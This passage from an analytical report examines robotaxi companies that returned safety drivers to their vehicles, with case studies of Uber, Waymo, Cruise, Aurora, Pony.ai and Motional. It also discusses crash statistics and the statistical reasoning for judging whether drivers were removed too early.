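This section covers only cases where a company put drivers back in vehicles that had already run without them. It excludes Waymo's restarts in new cities and groundings such as Zoox's. It also leaves out Baidu's cars in Wuhan, because the evidence that drivers returned comes from photographs on social media.

Uber and Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai controls, do not meet this test because their public rides had always had safety drivers. They are still useful comparisons because both stopped and later resumed under supervision.

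Waymo's first reversal is harder to classify. In November 2017, about 100 of its minivans were driving around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, without a test driver, according to *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* (Korosec, 2017). A year later, The Information's *Waymo's Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and 'Driver Fatigue'* reported that Waymo had recently put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes because of safety concerns. Highways Magazine's *Waymo "plays it safe" using safety drivers in testing* (2018) repeated The Information's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

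According to The Information, Waymo's safety drivers had generally spent the previous year in the passenger seat or the back seat, so many of the "driverless" cars had still carried an employee. If those employees could stop the car, the arrangement was like Cruise's in Houston, and moving them back to the driver's seat was a smaller change than it sounds.

The report is probably right, because later events fit it. When Waymo launched its Waymo One ride service that December, the service ran almost entirely with backup drivers, according to Phoenix New Times. In October 2019 the company told customers that "completely driverless" cars were on the way, and by December Hawkins (2019) had ridden through Chandler in a minivan with no driver. The return of backup drivers therefore lasted about a year.

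### Uber's crash, return and sale

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

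Uber relied on the driver to brake in an emergency. Its system would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and Uber kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking off while its system was driving. The driver's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

An attentive driver could have stopped before hitting Herzberg. The car was about 350 feet from her when the system first detected her, and nothing blocked the driver's view. At 45 miles per hour, the car would have travelled 165 feet during a 2.5-second takeover and about 97 more under hard braking, stopping almost 90 feet short of her.

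The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers. Uber had found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.

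Uber stopped all its public-road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It laid off about 100 safety drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and replaced them with about 55 "mission specialists", according to Route Fifty (2018). Pennsylvania then allowed it to test for a year, with a second person on board at speeds of 25 miles per hour or more.

On 20 December 2018, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two people in every car. The cars would drive only on weekdays, in daylight and in good weather, according to the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018). Eleven months later, Uber was still limiting them to a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour.

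Uber had corrected much of what went wrong in Tempe. In its simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, limited each safety driver to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the safety driver looked away for several seconds.

Investors still backed the unit in 2019, after the crash and the return, when SoftBank, Toyota and Denso paid $1 billion for about 14 per cent of it. But the unit was burning roughly $500 million a year, and by the autumn of 2020 it was on course to run out of money by the end of 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). Uber wanted to make a profit in 2021, and SoftBank and other investors had been pressing its chief executive for months to reconsider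 the project.

In December 2020, Uber sold its autonomous car unit to Aurora. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26 per cent stake. The sale valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

Uber has since returned to robotaxis as an investor and booking platform, but this is a new programme, since its earlier engineers and technology went to Aurora. On 24 November 2026, it announced driverless tests in Palo Alto and three nearby cities, using Lucid's cars and Nuro's driving system. Employees will ride first, and the partners plan to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027 (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). Electrek had earlier expected a launch in 2026, after several months in which Uber employees rode with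 safety drivers.

### Why GM stopped funding Cruise

GM said in December 2024 that it was ending Cruise's robotaxi work because of the time and money needed to expand the business and because of growing competition. It did not mention the 2023 crash or the safety drivers in its statement. Mary Barra told analysts that launching, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

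Cruise had run up operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. The article put GM's investment at $2.4 billion, but Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put it at more than $10 billion. The two figures presumably count different kinds of funding.

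Competitors included Waymo, which was expanding into more cities, and Tesla, which planned to start a robotaxi business in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

Safety drivers' wages do not seem to have made Cruise too expensive for GM. According to Mathews, Cruise lost $791 million from July to September 2023, when it was still running its driverless service, and $435 million in the same months of 2024, when its cars had people behind the wheel. GM had cut costs in between. The delay probably did more damage, because GM spent another year paying for a business with no driverless service to sell while Waymo's lead grew. In October 2024, Barra was reportedly still considering outside investors.

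### Motional's pause and restart

Motional got into similar financial trouble without having brought drivers back. Hyundai and the car-technology company Aptiv had set it up in 2020 with $2 billion each. It gave more than 100,000 rides through Uber and Lyft, all with safety drivers at the wheel, according to IoT World Today's *Motional Axes Jobs, Puts Driverless Taxi Rollout on Hold*. KED Global reported that Motional had postponed its commercial launch from the end of 2023 to 2024.

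Aptiv then decided to stop funding Motional. It had forecast a loss of about $340 million on its stake for 2024, according to *Hyundai picks up some Aptiv shares of Motional for $448M* (Wessling, 2024). Quartz reported that Hyundai agreed to spend $900 million to keep Motional going and ended up with about 85 per cent of the company.

A week later, in May 2024, Motional halted its Las Vegas service. It laid off 129 people in Nevada, according to Transport Topics' *Motional Halts Las Vegas Commercial Self-Driving Operations*, and about 40 per cent of its staff overall. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the company then replaced its old software with a single AI model that handles everything from sensing to steering.

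Motional relaunched its rides with Uber in Las Vegas on 13 March 2026 with a person at the wheel. It switched to paid driverless service on 2 December, according to *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026). The fleet is only "a handful of vehicles" (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*), and the service is too new to show whether the restart will last. Hyundai seems prepared to wait, since its executive chair, Chung Euisun, conceded that the group was lagging behind Tesla and Chinese companies and expected to catch up in about two years.

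### How the cases turned out

| Programme | Had it removed the driver? | Return under supervision | Later driverless operation | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No | December 2018 | None by this unit | Sold to Aurora in December 2020 | NTSB, Los Angeles Times |
| Waymo, Arizona | Yes, but employees often stayed in the car | Autumn 2018 | By December 2019 | Largest US robotaxi company | The Information, Hawkins |
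| Pony.ai, California | Yes | November 2021 | None reported in California | Driverless services in four Chinese cities | South China Morning Post |
| Cruise | Yes | October 2023, and again in May 2024 after a full stop | None, only tests with a supervisor in the passenger seat | Closed by GM in December 2024 | Mathews, GM |
| Aurora | Yes | May 2025, with an observer | From July 2026, in another maker's trucks | Expanding | Urmson, FleetOwner |
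| Motional | Not for public rides | March 2026, after a pause | 2 December 2026 | Small driverless service | Motional, Nam |
| Waymo, US freeways | Yes | November 2026 | Not yet | Surface-street service continues | Potter |

Of the four programmes that brought drivers back and have a known result, Waymo's in Arizona and Aurora's returned to driverless operation, while Cruise's and Pony.ai's in California did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of programmes that return to driverless operation is about 7 to 93 per cent. Adding Uber and Motional makes the count three in six, and the interval is still about 12 to 88 per cent.

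### What a returned driver costs

Suppose a robotaxi runs 16 hours a day and its safety drivers cost $30 an hour, or $480 a day. If the car gives 25 rides at an average of $15, it takes in $375, so the company loses $105 a day before it pays for charging, cleaning, repairs or remote staff. The car would need to give 32 rides a day just to cover the drivers.

The loss is larger if the company can't charge fares, as Cruise couldn't in California. It would then lose the full $480 per car, or $960 with two people in each car, as Cruise had in Phoenix.

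These wages would hurt a large commercial service most, such as Waymo's with its roughly 4,000 vehicles. For a company still developing its system, engineers and other fixed costs matter more than drivers' wages. If Cruise had put one driver at a time in each of the 950 cars in its 2023 recall, it would have spent about $456,000 a day. It lost about $4.7 million a day in the summer of 2024.

Most of the financial damage from a return to supervised driving can therefore come from delay. Each extra month costs about as much as the last and postpones income from driverless rides. Investors who accepted years of losses in return for a launch date may then refuse to invest more, as Aptiv did after Motional's launch slipped.

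Losing staff can slow the work further, but there is little public evidence that engineers quit because their cars had safety drivers again. Uber and Motional laid people off as they restructured, and the departures at Cruise followed its handling of the crash.

### Did the return cause the closure?

A serious crash can cause a company both to bring drivers back and to end the programme. Uber and Cruise are the only programmes in the table whose vehicles had killed or badly injured someone before drivers returned, and the only ones their parent companies gave up. If crashes had no bearing on which two of the six programmes with known results ended, there would be a 1 in 15 chance of it being these two. This suggests a link, but six cases are few, and a pattern like this is easy to find after the results are known.

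Programmes that were already weak may also be more likely to bring drivers back. Sherman (2018) reports in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing* that Uber's operators had to intervene every few miles on the rides reporters took when its Pittsburgh service opened in 2016. Even without the crash, Uber was far from being able to remove them. This explanation doesn't fit Waymo, which put drivers back in 2018 when it was ahead of its competitors.

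A list of companies that brought drivers back also leaves out companies that closed without doing so. Argo AI, for example, shut down in October 2022 after its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, decided to stop funding it, and it is not known to have brought drivers back. If such closures are common, a company that brought drivers back may have closed only because driverless cars are a very expensive business. A fair test would compare companies that brought drivers back with similar companies that removed them and never brought them back. Few companies can be compared this way because most are still testing with safety drivers.

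The return of drivers is a poor explanation for Uber's sale of its self-driving unit, because Uber raised $1 billion for the unit after they returned and sold it almost two years after testing resumed. The link is more plausible for Cruise, which had no driverless rides to sell in the 14 months between the crash and GM's decision to give up. But Cruise was already losing far more than it earned before it put drivers back, and Waymo would have been a strong competitor anyway.

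Aurora and Waymo show that a programme can continue after bringing drivers back. Aurora kept hauling freight with an observer in the driver's seat and went from one truck to 25. Waymo launched its ride service in Phoenix with drivers on board, and investors kept backing it, with the company announcing in 2020 that it had raised $2.25 billion. But these are favourable cases, because neither company was recovering from a crash like Uber's or Cruise's, and both had the money to continue.

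Waymo's return to supervised freeway driving in November 2026 is even less likely to end its programme, because the company can still sell driverless rides on surface streets.

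## Does bringing drivers back show that they were removed too early?

Bringing drivers back can be evidence that a company removed them too early, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the company brought them back. Aurora's reversal provides almost no evidence of this, because a truck maker asked for it. Cruise probably removed its drivers too early, at least given what its cars would do after hitting someone. Waymo's original freeway launch looks defensible on the public evidence, but its return to freeways in the summer of 2026 was probably premature.

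### What "too early" means

A company removed its drivers too early if the evidence available at the time did not justify removing them, whatever happened afterwards. Available evidence includes results the company could have obtained with ordinary tests. Otherwise, a company could defend a bad decision by pointing out that it never looked for the problem.

By this definition, a company can have a serious crash after a sound decision, or go years without one after a reckless decision. People find it hard to judge decisions this way. They tend to rate a decision by a result that the decision maker could not have known, which psychologists call outcome bias.

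*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias in five studies. In one, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Some of the decisions differed only in their outcomes. In one pair, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still depended on them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication of this study with 692 people, also found the effect.

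The opposite error is to excuse every failure as bad luck. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the person judging it doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A bad result then makes it more likely that the odds were bad from the start. They add that this is especially true when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators.

Companies publish little of their safety cases for driverless cars, so outsiders usually have to judge a decision to remove safety drivers partly by its outcome. They are right to think somewhat worse of the decision after a crash. California's DMV can read the safety case and ask for more data, so it has less need to rely on the outcome.

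### How much should a reversal count?

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of every 100 driver removals are premature, and that companies bring drivers back after 60 per cent of the premature removals and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Drivers would then return after 12 premature removals and 8 sound ones. Knowing that a company had brought drivers back would therefore raise the probability that it had removed them too early from 20 to 60 per cent.

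The table repeats the calculation for other events, starting from 20 per cent each time.

| What happens | Chance after a premature removal | Chance after a sound removal | Probability that the removal was premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company brings drivers back | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| A very cautious company brings drivers back | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A partner asks for a driver, for reasons unrelated to the evidence | The same | The same | 20% |
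| A partner asks, and is a little likelier to do so when the evidence is weak | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| No reversal | 40% | 90% | 10% |

How strongly a reversal suggests that drivers were removed too early depends on how much more often reversals follow premature removals than sound ones. Some reversals requested by partners are equally likely after either kind of removal, so they are not evidence that the removal was premature. The absence of a reversal is some evidence that the removal was sound, but a company that never brings drivers back may still have removed them too early.

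The result also depends on the assumed share of removals that were premature, and nobody knows the true share. If it were only 5 per cent, the same reversal would raise the probability that the removal was premature to just 24 per cent.

### Why faults appear after the driver has gone

A large fleet can quickly expose faults that a much smaller test fleet was unlikely to encounter. Suppose a company drives 2 million test miles without a certain kind of dangerous error. If the true rate is *r* errors per million miles, the chance of seeing none is e^(−2*r*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 1.5. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 per million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week could still make one or two such errors every week.

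If the true rate were much lower, at one error per 5 million miles, the company would have had a 67 per cent chance of finishing its test without seeing an error, but the larger fleet would still make about ten a year. Those errors alone would not prove that the company had tested badly.

The calculation also shows when chance is an unlikely explanation for an error-free test. If the fleet made five errors a week, a test of 2 million miles should have produced about ten, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 22,000. In that case, the test conditions probably differed from those of the service, or the system had changed since the test.

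A bound of 1.5 errors per million miles might be acceptable for stopping too far from the kerb, but not for driving at speed past road workers. For dangerous errors, a company also needs evidence from simulation, closed courses and engineering analysis, because road miles alone cannot rule out a rare fault before launch.

### How far can past safety support future driving?

Companies commonly deal with this problem by starting small and expanding as safe miles accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence this approach can justify. Their measure is the confidence horizon, which is how much further a fleet can drive before the risk of a first mishap exceeds an agreed limit.

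The simplest version of their method starts with the probability *p* that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. A company has to estimate this from its earlier testing and engineering work. If the fleet has already driven some distance without a mishap, the confidence that it will drive *k* times as far again without one is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*],

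where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far without a mishap. Since nobody knows *x*, the method uses whichever value gives the lowest confidence.

For example, suppose a company is 90 per cent sure that its system has no such fault, and its cars then drive a million miles without a mishap. The formula gives 94 per cent confidence that they will drive the next 5 million without one too. The worst case is a fault just rare enough to have stayed hidden so far, with about a 31 per cent chance of appearing in the first million miles and about an 84 per cent chance of appearing in the next 5 million.

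A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. With a fixed number of cars, one year without a mishap could support five more years at the same level of confidence. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the fleet drives five times the first year's distance in only √6 − 1 years, or about 17 months. A sudden jump in production shortens that period further. A company can therefore use the method to choose a growth rate that keeps the risk within its limit.

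The result depends on several assumptions:

- The vehicle and the way the company uses it stay the same.
- The roads and conditions of the past miles are representative of the future ones. Summer driving, for instance, cannot support a claim about winter.
- No mishap has happened yet. After even one, this version of the method gives no confidence in future operation.

The first of these is a serious problem for robotaxis because their software changes constantly. Bishop and colleagues explain that a company can still count its old miles if it convincingly shows that a change has not made the system less safe. A repair does not automatically meet that condition. Bishop and colleagues warn that with machine learning, successive repairs may make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

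They also don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car in ordinary traffic has no dangerous fault. For such a car, they assume a very low failure rate instead of zero faults, and the simple calculation then works only for a short early period. The calculation is more useful for deciding how fast to expand a small pilot than for judging a fleet as large as Waymo's.

### Which explanation fits each case?

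Four explanations can account for a reversal, and they have different implications for the original removal:

- **Poor evidence.** The company had too little evidence or misread what it had. It removed the driver too early.
- **Wrong domain.** The evidence was good for some roads or conditions, but the company also let its cars drive in others. It removed the driver too early in those conditions only.
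- **Changed system.** The removal was sound, but a later update or part introduced a fault. The mistake lies in how the company checked the change.
- **Non-safety cause.** A partner's business interests, for example, led to the return. The reversal is then no evidence about the removal.

Waymo's school-bus fault is a good example of a changed system, because the company traced it to a software update in August 2025. The cases in the table are harder to classify. Waymo's use of freeways takes up three rows because the company decided three times to let empty cars drive on them.

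| Case | Best explanation | Did the company remove the driver too early? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Poor evidence about what its cars would do after a collision | Probably |
| Pony.ai in California | Poor evidence or a changed system | Unclear |
| Aurora | Non-safety cause, or doubts about the truck's parts | The reversal is little evidence either way |
| Waymo's freeway launch, November 2025 | Wrong domain, for construction zones | Possibly, for construction zones |
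| Waymo's freeway driving after the April 2026 incidents | Poor evidence that its first measures were enough | Probably |
| Waymo's return to freeways, summer 2026 | Poor evidence that the repair worked | Probably |

Cruise's crash in October 2023 was bad luck in the sense that the company had good reason to think the exact sequence of events was very unlikely, since its cars had driven more than 5 million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

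But even without foreseeing the Nissan, the raised leg and the wrong map, Cruise could have asked what its car would do with a person lying against the bumper. Its engineers knew the car could hit a pedestrian, because they had already written a response for collisions with possible pedestrians. They could have tested that response with a dummy on a closed course. Either they did not run a good enough test or they accepted a result they should have rejected. This conclusion is only probable, because Cruise's full safety case is not public, and it does not extend to the rest of the car's driving.

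A Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a sign just over five months after California issued the company's driverless permit. Fixed obstacles are among the easier things to test for, and such an early crash in a fleet of at most 10 cars is a warning that the company may have removed its drivers too soon.

One crash is still too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. If each of the 10 cars drove 50 driverless miles a day between the permit and the crash, they covered about 80,000 miles in total, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one crash per 14,000 miles to one per 3 million. It would help to know whether the faulty software was already in the cars when Pony.ai removed the drivers, and whether earlier tests had revealed the fault. Pony.ai later lost its permit to test with safety drivers, but that was over those drivers' driving records, so it is not evidence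 about whether the company removed drivers too early.

Paccar had little to gain from an empty cab, so it is reasonable to think it would have asked for an observer however good Aurora's evidence was. If so, the request doesn't change the probability that Aurora removed its drivers too early. But Paccar knew its prototype parts better than anyone outside the company, and it may have been more likely to object if those parts were weak. That would raise the probability a little, as in the 27 per cent row of the earlier table.

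Aurora's return to driverless operation in July 2026 doesn't show that the 2025 launch was justified. The new trucks came from a different manufacturer and had different parts, so Aurora had to answer a different question in their safety case.

Waymo launched its freeway service after years of testing and a stage of employee rides. The launch was much more careful than most, and it looks sound for ordinary freeway driving.

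Incidents in construction zones are harder to defend, because these zones are so common that Waymo could have tested its cars in hundreds of them with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo may have done so, but it has not published a count.

The weakness was probably present at launch rather than introduced by a later software change. NHTSA's recall report lists production dates going back to March 2022 and does not identify a particular update as the cause.

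### When a fault comes back after its repair

After the April incidents in Phoenix, Waymo knew that its cars could miss closure signs, and it responded by limiting its operations. In May, it was running empty cars on Bay Area freeways without having fixed the problem. It had either lifted the April limits or never applied them there.

The summer return had more to justify it, including a software repair. But a failure after a repair is stronger evidence against a company than a first failure, because the company by then knows which danger to test for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of returns rely on a poorly tested repair. If the fault recurs after half of those returns and after 5 per cent of those with a well-tested repair, a recurrence raises the probability that the repair was poorly tested from 20 to 71 per cent.

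In this case, the fault kept coming back. Rivers reported that the new recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth, so the problem is evidently not confined to one set of sensors.

As with the school-bus fix, the repair may still have lowered the rate of failures. The summer recall report describes 13 entries in the 187 days from the public launch to 18 May, and the later recall lists 11 incidents in the 103 days from the return of public rides to 9 November. These counts show no improvement, but they are a poor measure of the rate because freeway service may have grown, the earlier report mentions "other events" that it doesn't describe, and the two recalls may count incidents differently. If Waymo's cars passed several times as many closures in the autumn, the repair could have lowered the failure rate a good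 deal.

Even so, a partial improvement was a weak basis for returning without drivers. One set of measures had already failed, and the next failure could have killed a road worker. Waymo could have kept specialists at the wheel until the cars had safely handled many different closures. Unless it had unpublished evidence that they had already done so, the summer return was too early.

### What do Waymo's crash statistics add?

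Waymo can reply that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares them with human drivers over the same distance for several kinds of crash.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
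| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It builds the human benchmark from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. Because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. It doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

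The driverless vehicles had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction too large to be luck. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, if the benchmark is right. IIHS, which classified the crashes itself, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

Deaths alone are harder to assess. The average American driver is involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. As Bishop and colleagues note, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do at least as well. If strong evidence from other sources had already made it 90 per cent confident that its cars were 100 times safer than that average, it would need about 69 million. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and includes them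 with serious injuries.

Zipper (2026), a critic of the statistics, says in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know. An interviewee in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside researchers would be more credible than Waymo's own, but pointed out that the data was available and nobody had done the work. The IIHS study has since partly met the objection that outside research was lacking.

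Others dispute which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Impact NYC compared it with New York City's taxi and for-hire drivers, and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim about serious crashes is wrong, and he is probably right. Waymo has about one serious crash per 90 million miles. For the claim to be true, the New York drivers would have to cause serious injuries about as rarely as the average American driver is involved in a death. More likely, the two sets of figures are based on different definitions of a serious crash. Comparing Waymo with sober, professional drivers would still be fairer than comparing it with everyone on the road, but Waymo says it lacks the public data to do so.

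Bryan Reimer's point about Waymo's constantly changing software applies here too, because these figures combine all the company's releases. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. That is a good defence of the overall average, but a dangerous new release could go unnoticed in it for some time. Reimer also told Sataua that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies are going to expand them. Waymo arguably meets that standard for serious injuries on surface streets, where a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is a factor of about 20, but an 82 per cent reduction in all injury crashes is a factor of less than six.

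In his criticisms of Cruise, Philip Koopman argues that a low average crash rate does not excuse a specific dangerous behaviour that the company could have found, such as speeding up towards a pedestrian. Bishop and colleagues describe his proposal to combine crash counts with earlier warning signs, such as near misses and takeovers, and to keep updating the safety case after launch. Waymo's freeway incidents show the value of this approach, because none of them hurt anyone and so injury records would not have revealed a problem.

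Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, which is its most important limit for this question. It therefore cannot show that Waymo was ready to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The comparison also does not cover snow, and its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day.

The figures also cannot prove that Waymo's earlier removals of drivers on surface streets were sound, because most of these miles came afterwards. Outcome bias can make a successful company's decisions look better than they were, just as it can make an unlucky company's look worse. The figures do make it more likely that Waymo's original safety case was good, and they are direct evidence for its later decisions. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through its safety case before each release.

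### Is willingness to reverse a sign of sound practice?

Any approval given in advance can be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples, and argue that risk estimates should explicitly include this possibility. A company that accepts this will decide before launch what would make it stop or bring drivers back.

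A very cautious company will sometimes put drivers back even when removing them was sound, so each of its reversals is weaker evidence of a mistake. In the earlier table, a reversal by such a company raises the probability that the removal was premature to only 33 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the more typical company. Regulators and journalists who treat every reversal as an admission of error give companies a reason to keep operating without drivers when they should stop.

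A quick reversal also limits the harm from a fault that testing missed. If a fleet makes 1.5 dangerous errors a week, a company that waits four weeks after the first error to put drivers back exposes the public to about six more. But this does not justify removing drivers on weak evidence, because the first error may kill someone, and the people at risk did not agree to take part in a test.

Waymo acted well by this standard in May. It restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, and told Quartz (2026) that it had done so voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators. Its willingness to stop reflects well on how it ran the service, but does not show that the repair was ready when the cars returned.

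Cruise did much worse by keeping its driverless cars on the road for weeks after it learned about the dragging. That decision was wrong whether or not Cruise had removed its drivers too early, because it had direct evidence of a dangerous fault and no fix for it.

Waymo's record in the autumn is closer to Cruise's than its record in May was. Its cars were still driving on freeways after eight closed-lane incidents, and three more happened on 9 November. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the recall on 21 November, ten days after the DMV's order. Waymo may have found some of the October incidents only when it searched its records for the recall. If it knew about them as they happened, it should have put its specialists back at the wheel before the DMV intervened.
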